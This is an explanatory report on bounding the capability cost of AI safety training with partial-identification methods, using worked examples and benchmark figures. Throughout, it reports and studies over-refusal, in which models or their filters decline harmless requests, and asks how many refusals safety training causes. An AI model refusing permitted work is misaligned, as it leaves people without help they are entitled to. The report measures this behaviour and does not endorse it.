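# Bounding the capability cost of safety training when no base model can be observed

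## What safety training may cost, and why outsiders cannot measure it directly

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build them train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and to behave acceptably in other ways. This safety training can also make a model refuse a harmless question that looks harmful, or do somewhat worse at tasks unrelated to safety. The size of the loss matters to people who pay for these models and to anyone deciding how much safety training is enough.

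To measure how safety training affects a model's capability, one would give the same test to the model with and without that training and compare the scores. But outsiders have only the model as sold, and the developer may never have made a version without safety training. It may still be possible to confine the effect to a range. Econometricians do this with partial identification, a well-established set of methods for working out what data and assumptions imply about a quantity when they limit it without fixing its exact value. No published study seems to have applied these methods to safety training.

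### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes every stage. Pretraining for these models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

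Later training turns the base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later recipes descend from. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample requests, and trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards higher scores.

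Newer recipes keep this order but change the methods. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the training steps for the earlier OLMo 2 models. Their preference training works directly on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, without a reward model. Their reinforcement learning stage scores answers with a fixed rule, such as a check that the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

Developers do safety training mostly by adding data and rewards to the stages above, rather than in a separate stage. They add demonstrations of polite refusal, pairs in which the refusal is the better answer, and rewards for declining. The instruction-tuning data for OLMo 2, for example, includes a category labeled "Safety and Non-Compliance." *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks unsafe answers across the released stages of the smaller Olmo 3 model. On SORRY-Bench, a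 collection of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After instruction tuning, the rate for the conversational branch was 3.0%. Preference training raised it again, and the finished model ended at 3.9%. Nearly all of the change therefore came with instruction tuning, but these figures describe whole stages, each of which contains far more than safety data.

Safety work can also begin during pretraining, so a base model may already reflect some of it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the pretraining mix improves a model's later behavior, with only a marginal effect on general abilities. OpenAI says its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra ran from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Here, "safety training" means only safety work done after pretraining, and anything the developer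 did during pretraining counts as part of the starting point.

### Filters around the model

A user of a commercial assistant rarely interacts with the trained model alone. The assistant also has a safeguard layer, made up of classifiers that inspect requests and answers, filters that block some of them, and routing that sends others to a different model. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (Understanding AI) reports that, soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the filters responded to the question "What is protein?" by moving the user to a weaker model. The safeguard layer caused this, though to a user it can look like a fault of the model. The developer can adjust that layer separately from the model, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later cut the biology blocks by about 85%.

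Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations with a suitable purpose can apply for Mythos. The performance gap between the two measures how much capability the safeguards take away. For the previous pair, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, cites a loss of 5.1 points in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

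Mythos has had safety training, so it cannot stand in for a model without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 pair reports that the shared model, with the production filters off and no special instructions, gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful single requests. Both models have the refusals that training produced, so subtracting Fable's score from Mythos's cancels out the effect of safety training.

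Some safeguards are hard to classify because they depend on both training and the system around the model. OpenAI has trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can shift, and the surrounding system makes that boundary more conservative for users whom the company has flagged as a possible high risk.

### The cost and its name

With training and filters apart, the quantity of interest is easy to write down. Let the comparison model be the one that would exist if the developer had left out the safety training and kept everything else the same, filters included. Then

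capability cost = score of the comparison model − score of the deployed model

on some stated test. A positive number is a loss. The number can also be negative, since nothing rules out that safety examples teach a model something useful. And where a filter would have stopped the request anyway, safety training costs nothing on that request, because the comparison model would have run into the same filter.

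The common name for such a loss is "alignment tax". Wiktionary's earliest attested use of the term is a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested for the tax at Anthropic. They first tried a prompt without any training, placing 4,600 words of invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, 14 in all, before the user's request. Small models became worse at tasks such as writing code, "presumably because they are confused by it", while large ones did about as well as before. A few months later Ouyang and colleagues used the term for losses caused by training. Their reinforcement learning lowered GPT-3's results on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and they recovered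 much of the loss by mixing in updates that kept the model close to its pretraining text.

Researchers still use the term "alignment tax" loosely. Young (2026) complains in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* that they mostly mean a difference in test scores before and after alignment. The newer phrase "safety tax" often means the same thing.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team behind the 2022 experiment, separated the loss of performance from the money and effort that alignment takes and from the delay before release. Only performance is at issue here. Both his definition and the 2022 measurement use the pretrained model as the baseline, but "before alignment" can mean several different models.

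### Which model without safety training?

**The base model.** *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the safety-trained model's score. This definition is attractive to outsiders because some developers publish their base models. But later training does much more than make a model safe. Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at each stage of later training in their reasoning model. In the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later training raises the score partly by adding new skill and partly because base models, in Leike's words, "aren't trying to help you".

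The difference between base and deployed model therefore adds up two things that pull in opposite directions:

base − deployed = (base − comparison) + (comparison − deployed)

The last bracket is the capability cost, and the one before it is minus the gain from all the other later training. Suppose the base model scores 45, the comparison model 75 and the deployed model 72. The true cost is 3 points, but base minus deployed is −27, and a reader who took that figure as the cost would conclude that safety training had improved the model by 27 points. Publishing the base model would not let outsiders measure the cost, because scores of 45 and 72 fit a gain of 27 with no cost as well as a gain of 40 with a cost of 13.

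The base model may not be a clean starting point even for the rest of later training. For example, Olmo 3's developers put instruction data and worked reasoning into the last part of its base training to prepare the model for later training.

Developers often keep an internal "helpful-only" version of a model, which assists without refusing. Anthropic mentions one among the versions that exist during training, and used it to test how well Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, a test that refusals would spoil. Such a version has had much of the later training, so it is far closer to the comparison model than the base model is. But the developer made it for another purpose. If engineers actively trained it to comply, or took it from a different point in the training run, it differs from the deployed model in more than the missing safety training. The size of the resulting error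 depends on details that developers seldom publish.

The comparison model is one given the same later training with only the safety data left out, and researchers working in the open have built small versions of it. *Tulu 3* (2024), a public recipe for later training, removed only the safety datasets from its instruction-tuning mix and trained again; most skills stayed about the same. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) trained two models from one 8-billion-parameter base model. Both received the same 60,000 instruction examples, but one also received 20,000 safety examples and the other 20,000 more ordinary examples.

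The two designs are slightly different experiments. Leaving out the safety data gives the model less training overall, whereas replacing it with other data keeps the amount fixed but trains the model more on other things. "All else kept the same" could describe either design, so anyone who reports a cost should state which they mean. Both designs also changed only instruction tuning. For a commercial model, one would also have to remove the safety material from preference training and reinforcement learning.

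Even so, this is the right comparison, because it answers the question people are asking. Companies are deciding whether to include safety material, and how much, in training that will happen regardless, rather than choosing between a finished assistant and a raw base model. A company that dropped safety training might spend the freed effort on something else, perhaps on making the model better at code, but a figure that included those gains would measure what the company did with its engineers.

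### Refusals and their causes

Over-refusal, which means declining a request that a stated standard counts as harmless, is in a sense the drawback of safety training that anyone can measure. A tester can write down the standard, collect requests that meet it, send them to the deployed model and count the refusals. Anthropic does this with sensitive but acceptable prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API with no special instructions, and 0.34% on the consumer website, where the company adds instructions. The production filters were off for these tests, so neither figure would include a blocked question about protein.

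Such a count does not reveal how many of the refusals the safety training caused. An attributable refusal is one that would not have occurred without that training, so identifying one again depends on the comparison model. A model can also decline because it lacks a file it needs, misreads the request, or has learned from its pretraining text how a cautious assistant talks. There is some evidence for the last reason. The prompt used by Askell and colleagues contained no example of refusing a dangerous request, yet their models often avoided harmful behavior. Similarly, 61% of the Olmo 3 base model's responses to harmful requests did not count as unsafe answers, though some of those may have been rambling rather than refusals.

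The model's weights are the same with and without the company's website instructions, so the instructions evidently account for the rise in refusals from zero to 0.34%. But safety training may also be a cause of those refusals if the instructions only work on a model that has learned to refuse. Transcripts don't record either cause.

The over-refusal rate is an upper bound on how often a model refuses harmless requests because of safety training, but not on the total capability lost, because safety training can also worsen the answers the model does give. Yoon and colleagues found signs of this in cases where neither of the two models they compared had refused.

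### Who can see which model

Developers can see everything they have made, including the base model, the intermediate snapshots, the helpful-only version, and the model with its filters on and off. They do not automatically have the comparison model, which requires a separate training run. That run need not use a prohibitive amount of computing. Ettinger and colleagues report that later training took about 9 of the 56 days they spent producing their large reasoning model on 1,024 processors, and pretraining took the rest. Companies that now do much more reinforcement learning would presumably need more computing.

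Invited evaluators see what the developer agrees to show them. Anthropic gives outside testers versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and considers their results when it judges risk. Government testers have much the same access, though a law or an agreement may require the company to share more. Customers vetted by Anthropic get the same safety-trained model with looser filters. Everyone else, including most academic researchers and journalists, uses the deployed model through a website or a programming interface.

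Downloadable weights are often not enough to measure the cost of safety training. The developers of Qwen 3, for example, published the finished 32-billion-parameter model without its base model. Even when a base model is available, the safety data usually isn't, and without it nobody can be sure that a comparison model leaves out only that data. A few projects publish the base model, the training data and a copy of the model after each stage of later training. *Represented but misread* (2026) draws on several of them, including OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the Apertus models. An outsider with enough computing power can train the comparison model for these projects. Yoon and colleagues concede that their method does not apply to closed models, and they leave estimating the cost for those models to future work.

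### A range in place of a number

Suppose a baker wants to know how many fewer loaves she sold on Saturday because of a road closure. She baked 200 and sold 140. The Saturday before, with the road open, she sold 185, so she might estimate the loss at 45 loaves. This single estimate is right only if she would otherwise have sold the same number on both Saturdays, which might not be true if it rained on one of them.

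She had only 200 loaves, so she could not have sold more than that with the road open, and the closure lost her at most 60 sales. If she also assumes that the closure brought nobody in, she would have sold at least the 140 she did sell, so the loss is between 0 and 60. That assumption fails if the diversion ran past her door. Her sales with the road open could then have been as low as zero, which would make the loss −140, a gain of 140 loaves. Counting the till more carefully will not narrow these limits, but finding out where the diversion ran might.

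The 140 loaves represent the deployed model's score, and the 200 represent full marks on the test. The same Saturday with the road open represents the comparison model.

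## What the deployed model's scores imply on their own

The baker's range is a simple case of a method that the economist Charles Manski began developing in 1989 for researchers who want to know an average but can see only some of the outcomes that go into it.

### Worst-case bounds

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) recounts an early example from Manski in which researchers interview a group of homeless people and want to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of them by then. Say they find 70 out of 100, and 28 of those have a home. The figure for the whole group is then between 28%, if none of the 30 missing people has a home, and 58%, if all of them do. The range is 30 points wide because 30% of the outcomes are missing. Molinari calls such limits worst-case bounds because they require no assumptions about the missing people.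 The data alone can't narrow them, since any number of the 30 missing people could have a home.

Estimating a treatment's effect is also a missing-data problem, because we can't observe how a patient who takes a drug would have done without it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. The range of possible values for a treatment's average outcome is then as wide as the share of people who did not receive that treatment. The effect is the difference between two such averages, so its range is as wide as the two shares added together, which is 1 if everyone received one treatment or the other.

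For safety training, test items take the place of patients. Every item went to the deployed model and none went to the comparison model, so one missing share is 0 and the other is 1. Moving from patients to test items is a new application, but it needs no new mathematics. Write p for the share of items that the deployed model answers correctly, r for the share it refuses, and w for the share it attempts and gets wrong, so that p + r + w = 1. The comparison model's score could be anything from 0 to 1. Subtracting p from both ends gives

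−p ≤ capability cost ≤ 1 − p

This range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero, so the deployed model's scores alone cannot show whether safety training hurt or helped the model.

A high score puts a tight upper limit on how much safety training can have lowered it. A model that scores 97% on a test can have lost at most 3 points, because its score could not have been above 100% without that training. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*, an independent test report, gives that model 95.00% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, so safety training cannot have lowered its score there by more than 5 points.

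At the other end, the range allows safety training to have raised that score by 95 points. Nobody believes this, but it can't be ruled out from the score alone. Ruling it out takes an assumption about how training works, and the method requires an evaluator to state that assumption and show how much it changes the answer.

### What each assumption removes

An item can contribute to the cost in only three ways. Let

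- a be the share of items that the deployed model refused and the comparison model would get right,
- d be the share that the deployed model attempted and got wrong and the comparison model would get right,
- g be the share that the deployed model got right and the comparison model would fail.

Then

capability cost = a + d − g

Without assumptions, a can be anything from 0 to r, d from 0 to w, and g from 0 to p, which gives the worst-case range again. Each assumption below limits one or more of these quantities.

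Suppose a model answers 80% of a test correctly, refuses 8% and gets 12% wrong. With no further assumptions, its capability cost lies between −80 and 20 points.

### Assuming that safety training never helps

Manski's *Monotone Treatment Response* (1997) derives what follows if a treatment can move every person's outcome in only one direction. He applied this to markets and production, where economists commonly assume, for example, that nobody buys more of a product because its price went up. The corresponding assumption here is that safety training never turns a failed item into a correct one. That sets g to zero, so the capability cost lies between 0 and 1 − p, which is 0 to 20 points for the invented model.

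The lower bound of zero comes entirely from the assumption, so an evaluator who reports a cost "between 0 and 20 points" on this basis has assumed, rather than shown, that safety training doesn't raise the score. For the average cost, a much weaker assumption than Manski's gives the same range of 0 to 1 − p. Safety training may correct the model's answers on some items, as long as it spoils at least as many others. This version is easier to believe, but it still amounts to assuming that the average cost isn't negative.

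Molinari points out that monotone bounds stay informative even when nobody received one of the treatments, while worst-case bounds do not. For example, if nobody in a survey stayed in education for 20 years, worst-case bounds limit the average wage after 20 years only to the range of the wage scale. But suppose an extra year of schooling never lowers anyone's wage. Everyone in the survey had less than 20 years, so with 20 years each person would have earned at least their actual wage, and the average would be at least the actual average. Under the same kind of assumption, the unobserved comparison model correctly answers every question that the deployed model does. In the invented example, this narrows the range for the comparison model's score from 0–100% to 80–100%.

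One could equally assume the opposite, that safety training never hurts. Perhaps the safety examples teach a model to read questions more carefully, and it refuses only items it would have failed anyway. Then a and d are zero, and the cost lies between −p and 0, or between −80 and 0 points for the invented model. Any deployed score is compatible with both assumptions, so the score cannot show which is right. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) gives a test for assumptions of this kind, but the test requires the average outcome both with and without the treatment.

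Their paper also deals with random outcomes, which matter for language models because they choose their words partly at random. A model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next, so its outcome on an item is a probability. Watson and Beckers prove that bounds without assumptions carry over unchanged to such systems. Monotonicity carries over less well because, if the two models' random outcomes are independent, the strict version requires the comparison model to always solve any problem that the deployed model ever solves. If the deployed model solves a problem in six runs out of ten, the comparison model would have to solve it in every run. Watson and Beckers propose a weaker condition, stochastic monotonicity, which requires only that the comparison model be at least as likely to get each item right. This is far more plausible, and it gives the same range for the average cost,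 0 to 1 − p.

### Assuming that only refusals cost anything

Under the stronger refusal-only assumption, safety training reduces capability only by making the model refuse, and any answer the model still attempts is the one it would have given without the training. Then d and g are both zero, only a remains, and the capability loss is between 0 and r. For the invented model, the loss is therefore at most 8 points.

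The assumption lowers the top of the range by 12 points, the share of items that the invented model attempted and got wrong. Any harm that safety training did to the quality of its answers would be among those 12 points. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers used the term "alignment tax" for losses of this type in reading comprehension and translation. The refusal-only range therefore excludes by assumption what many people mean by the tax, and it needs evidence from models on which researchers can run the experiment.

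Once an evaluator makes this assumption, a refusal counts as a missing answer, and the range is Manski's range for missing data. Some AI benchmarks already calculate such ranges for other reasons. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), an image-recognition test with 500 pictures, reports the accuracy of one GPT model as 51.4–51.6% because one response failed for technical reasons and could have been right or wrong. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models predict the answers of 430 people, allows for each missing prediction being anything from perfect to completely wrong. Ignoring sampling error, the sign of the difference stayed the same across the whole range in 256 of its 270 comparisons. Neither paper examines what caused the missing answers.

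The lower bound of zero depends on how the test scores refusals. Most tests mark them as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark made from Japanese licensing exams for medical professions, does this to stop models from raising their accuracy by skipping difficult questions. Under that rule, answering can never score worse than refusing. Other tests subtract points for wrong answers, so refusing can score better than answering. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, the refusal-only range runs from −r to r. For the invented model, that is −8 to 8 points, so the refusals may have raised its score.

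### Taking out what the filters blocked

Some of the refusals counted in r come from filters rather than the model. Safety training has no capability cost on those items, because the comparison model has the same filters. If the filters block a share b of all items, the upper bound on the capability cost falls from 1 − p to 1 − p − b, without any assumption about training.

This correction can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch. Evaluators could send a blocked prompt to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18% when Opus answered the blocked prompts and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so refusals must have affected at least 37.6% of the questions. An evaluator who attributed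 these refusals to the model rather than the filters would report a refusal-only range with an upper end of 37.6 points or more. But if the filters caused all of them, safety training lowered the score by at most 6.8 points, because Fable and Opus together failed 6.8% of the questions.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a newer result that is very close to the invented model's. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model and its stand-ins scored 85.02%, or 79.03% when the 23 tasks out of 267 that needed a stand-in counted as failures. The model therefore passed 211 tasks without help (79.0%), needed help on 23 (8.6%) and failed 33 (12.4%). If the 23 were the model's refusals, and safety training lowers the score only through refusals, the loss is between 0 and 8.6 points. If the filters blocked all 23, the same assumption puts the loss at exactly zero. Without that assumption, it could still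 be as high as 12.4 points.

To separate the two kinds of refusal, testers had to search the logs, because Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. This is worth doing even for broad tests, since Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, found that the safeguards sent about 8% of tasks in its index to Opus, mostly science questions.

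### How difficult the refused items are

The refusal-only range reaches r only if the comparison model would get every refused item right. That seems too generous when the deployed model fails many of the items it does attempt. Suppose, then, that refused items are no easier than attempted ones. The model gets p/(1 − r) of its attempts right, so the comparison model would get at most that share of the refused items right, and the cost is at most

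r × p/(1 − r)

For the invented model, the success rate on attempted items is 80/92, or 87.0%. The loss is at most 8 × 0.870, or 7.0 points.

This is a case of the monotone instrumental variable, which Manski and Pepper (2008) discuss in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*. Researchers often assume that two groups would have the same average outcome. Manski and Pepper assume only that one group's average is at least as high as the other's. They note that the method applies directly to missing outcomes and cite work on wages, which researchers can observe only for people with jobs.

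A common shortcut, corresponding to the upper end of this range, is to drop refused items and report the score on the rest, which is 87.0% here. Using that figure as the comparison model's score puts the cost at exactly 7.0 points. This is right only if the refusal-only assumption holds and refused and attempted items are equally difficult. Manski considers the general form of the equal-difficulty assumption, that data are "missing at random", rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies language models as judges of other texts, found that one model declined a quarter of the items in a task while another declined none of them. It therefore reports the score on answered items alongside worst-case bounds, which are wide where refusals are common.

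The refused items may also be the easier ones. A filter blocked "What is protein?", a very easy biology question, because of its subject, and a model could learn to refuse on the same basis. If refused items are no harder than attempted ones, the comparison model gets at least 87.0% of them right, and the invented model's capability cost is between 7.0 and 8 points. An evaluator who can read the refused questions may well be able to judge which case applies.

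Assuming that refused items are no easier than answered ones makes little difference to the bound when a model scores well, but more on hard tests. For example, a model might answer 20% of items correctly, refuse 8% and get 72% wrong. If safety training lowers scores only through refusals, it could have lowered this model's score by up to 8 points. If the refused items are also no easier than the answered ones, the maximum falls to 1.7 points.

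### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption about safety training | Range of the cost | Invented model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | −p to 1 − p | −80 to 20 |
| It never turns a failed item into a correct one | 0 to 1 − p | 0 to 20 |
| It costs capability only through refusals | 0 to r | 0 to 8 |
| It costs capability only through refusals, and refused items are no easier than attempted ones | 0 to r × p/(1 − r) | 0 to 7.0 |
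| It never turns a correct item into a failed one | −p to 0 | −80 to 0 |

The test results are identical in every row, so the ranges narrow only because the evaluator assumes more. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Someone who doubts that safety training leaves attempted answers unchanged can accept the range of 0 to 20 points and reject the range of 0 to 8 without disputing any of the measurements.

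An assumption's effect also depends on which others have already been made. Taken alone, the assumption that refused items are no easier than attempted ones has no effect on the range, because the comparison model might get every item right, attempted or refused. It narrows the range only after the refusal-only assumption has fixed the success rate on attempted items. Manski and Pepper found a similar pattern in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*. By itself, an assumption based on aptitude test scores gave little information about the value of schooling, but it gave fairly tight bounds when combined with two other monotonicity assumptions.

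An evaluator can also choose an assumption between two rows of the table. For example, they might assume that safety training spoiled attempted answers on at most 2% of all items and improved them on at most 1%. The invented model's capability cost then lies between −1 and 10 points. The deployed model's scores provide no evidence for these limits, so it makes sense to show the range for several choices, as Watson and Beckers recommend for the limits in their own method.

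### How many refusals the training caused

The same reasoning applies to over-refusal. A refusal is attributable if safety training caused it. If the deployed model refuses a share f of harmless prompts, then with no assumptions, the share of harmless prompts with an attributable refusal can be anywhere from 0 to f. For example, if a model refuses 4% of harmless prompts, safety training may have caused anywhere from none to all of those refusals.

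*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) studies the general form of this question. It defines the "probability of necessity" as the probability that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both occurred. Epidemiologists ask this about a disease and an exposure, and courts ask it about an injury and the person who may be liable. If safety training is the cause and a refusal is the event, the probability of necessity is the attributable fraction of the counted refusals. Tian and Pearl show that it can be anything from 0 to 1 when the only evidence is records of who was exposed and who fell ill, with no experiment or assumption that substitutes for one.

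Monotonicity helped with the cost, but assuming here that safety training never prevents a refusal does not narrow the range. The comparison model may still refuse every prompt that the deployed model refuses, or none of them, so the range remains 0 to f. Tian and Pearl find that, in general, monotonicity adds nothing to such records on their own. Assumptions about order are sometimes too weak to help in other problems as well. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study how common a feature is in a set of items that only language models have labeled. Under several plausible assumptions about order, the answer could still be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

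The lower bound on attributable refusals can be above zero only if there is a known limit on how often the comparison model refuses. If it refuses at most a share u of the same prompts, at least a share f − u of the prompts are attributable refusals. For example, when f is 4% and u is 1%, attributable refusals make up at least 3% of prompts, or three quarters of all refusals. Tian and Pearl express this as a ratio. If an event is more than twice as common with the cause as without it, and no other factor distorts the comparison, the cause was more likely than not necessary in any given case. Courts have often used this threshold as a criterion for legal responsibility.

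Setting u to zero would ignore the harmless prompts that a model refuses for reasons other than safety training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measures refusals on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, before its own safety training begins. The finished assistant model Qwen3-8B already refused 2.0% of the prompts, and another model refused 0.8%, so attributing all later refusals to the new training would overstate its effect. These figures can't be used to estimate u for a commercial model, though, because Qwen3-8B had already been through its developer's own post-training.

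Monotonicity becomes useful once u is known exactly. If the deployed model refuses 4% of prompts and the comparison model refuses exactly 1%, attributable refusals make up between 3% and 4% of prompts. The share is 4% if safety training created refusals on 4% of prompts and removed them from a different 1%. If safety training never removes a refusal, as monotonicity assumes, the share is exactly 3%.

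Random outputs make even that answer less clear. Suppose the deployed model refuses a prompt in 30 runs out of 100 and the comparison model refuses it in 10. If the chance events that make the comparison model refuse would always make the deployed model refuse too, 20 of the 30 refusals are attributable. If chance works independently in the two models, as Watson and Beckers assume, 27 are, because the comparison model would have answered in 90% of those runs. The difference in refusal rates is 20 points in both cases. That difference is probably the better quantity for a language model evaluator to report, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how the comparison model would have responded in a run that never took place.

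### Longer tests and harder tests

A longer test does not narrow any of these ranges. Whether it has 100 items or 100,000, the range without assumptions is 100 points wide. More items reduce the sampling error in p, r and w, which is a separate problem, but each new item also adds a missing answer from the comparison model. Manski makes the same point about surveys, where a larger sample also includes more people who do not respond. He writes that only better data can help, which in the homelessness study would mean finding more of the missing people. Here it would mean observing something that resembles the comparison model.

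An easier test gives a lower upper limit on the cost, but only for the abilities it measures. Fable 5's 95.00% on SWE-bench Verified limits the cost to 5 points on that test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives its score as 53%, which allows a cost of up to 47 points. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, it passed 22.0%, so the limit is 78 points. The limit is low on the easy test because even a much better model could score only slightly higher. Suppose safety training had halved a model's ability to solve research problems in mathematics. The model might still score 99% on school arithmetic, with or without that training, and an evaluator who tested only arithmetic would correctly report a cost of at most 1 point.

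Applying that figure to research mathematics would be what Manski calls wishful extrapolation, the use of untenable assumptions to reach beyond the data. Even a partial overlap between the test and the work helps little. Suppose 30% of a company's work resembles a test on which the model scores 97%, and the other 70% is untested. Safety training could have lowered performance by at most 3 points on the tested part and by as much as 100 on the rest, which allows a loss of up to 70.9 points overall.

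## Experiments on models whose training stages are all public

Researchers can give an open model the same test before and after a training stage. This makes it easier to study two questions that a deployed model's scores can't answer: whether safety training ever corrects an answer, and whether it reduces capability other than by causing refusals.

Some researchers compare the checkpoints, or saved copies, that developers release after each stage of post-training. Each stage teaches much besides safety, so changes between checkpoints are not due to safety training alone. Other researchers train a finished open model further on only safety examples. Any change then comes from that extra training, but it may reduce capabilities more than developers' usual practice of mixing safety data with much other material.

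### Refusals that hide an answer

Under the refusal-only assumption, a model that refuses a question still contains its old answer. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for such answers by giving 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. A model might have to imagine being Jordanian and rate from 1 to 4 the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. The researchers classed 47 questions as benign, 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive. The sensitive ones concern subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

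Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The paper calls this 11.5-point difference a "safety tax", but a difference between refusal rates does not directly measure lost capability. The difference was as high as 37.6 points for ALLaM-7B, a model specialized in Arabic. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones.

The researchers read a hidden answer from the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token before it writes one. Even when a reply began with "I cannot", the digits 1 to 4 each had a small chance of coming first. The researchers kept only the probabilities of these valid ratings, rescaled them to add up to 100% and used them as weights to calculate the average rating. Suppose the ratings 1, 2 and 3 had probabilities of 2%, 1% and 1%, and 4 had none. These rescale to 50%, 25% and 25%,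 so the hidden answer is 1.75.

Accuracy here means how close an answer is to the country's average in the survey. It is 1 minus the distance between the two ratings as a fraction of the scale's length. If the Jordanian average were 2.05, the hidden answer of 1.75 would be 0.3 away on a scale 3 points long, for an accuracy of 0.90.

On sensitive questions, the hidden answers behind refusals had an average accuracy of 0.718, against 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly. The hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models that had some later training. This supports the view that refusals block answers the model still has. It also counts against another assumption from the bounds, that refused items are no easier than attempted ones. The results by country are consistent with this, since the models were most accurate about Palestine and also refused most often when asked about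 it.

The checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model show how refusals and accuracy changed during training:

| Checkpoint | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

After instruction tuning, refusals nearly quadrupled, while accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose and then held steady. This is roughly what the refusal-only assumption implies. But the last column covers only the questions the model answered, and it answered fewer at each later stage. If it stopped attempting the questions it did worst on, its average could stay the same even as its answers to the others got worse. Zahraei and colleagues checked for this in the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model using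 only the questions that all four checkpoints answered. Accuracy on those still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference training.

The first two rows show that the refusal rate fell by more than half after instruction tuning, even though that training includes safety data. Some of the base model's "refusals" were probably text that never gave a rating, and instruction tuning teaches a model to answer in the expected form. A base model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the comparison model would refuse.

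The researchers also changed the models' internal activity while they were writing. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they added or subtracted varying amounts of a pattern of activity associated with refusing. Over 20 questions, the refusal rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and with the pattern subtracted, the model gave the answer its probabilities had indicated. In a Tulu 3 model, they copied activity from runs where the model answered about one country into runs where it refused to answer about another. The model then answered in 42 of 48 cases. This is stronger evidence than the hidden ratings because it concerns text the models actually wrote, though the 48 cases cover only 8 of the 29 sensitive questions.

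### How far the survey results go

The hidden ratings are noisy. When models did answer, their most probable digit matched their stated rating 92.5% of the time, but refused questions have no stated rating to compare it with. Reversing the order of the scale for one model changed the accuracy of a hidden rating by 0.147 on average, about five times the gap between hidden and open ratings. Zahraei and colleagues therefore use the hidden ratings only for averages over many questions.

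The gap also depends on which questions count as sensitive. On a wider set of 222 questions, which the researchers selected using sensitivity ratings from three language models, the average gap was zero. The full spread of hidden ratings was still closer to the spread of human answers, but by a smaller margin than before. The researchers conclude that the effect is limited to the few topics that safety training targets directly.

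Another language model labeled which replies were refusals, but human reviewers found an answer in 136 of 500 replies it had labeled that way. When the researchers excluded replies that were probably mislabeled, the gap between hidden and open answers grew slightly, so these mistakes don't explain the gap. They would still affect a bound, because if 27% of counted refusals are really answers, a refusal rate of 8% should be 5.8%.

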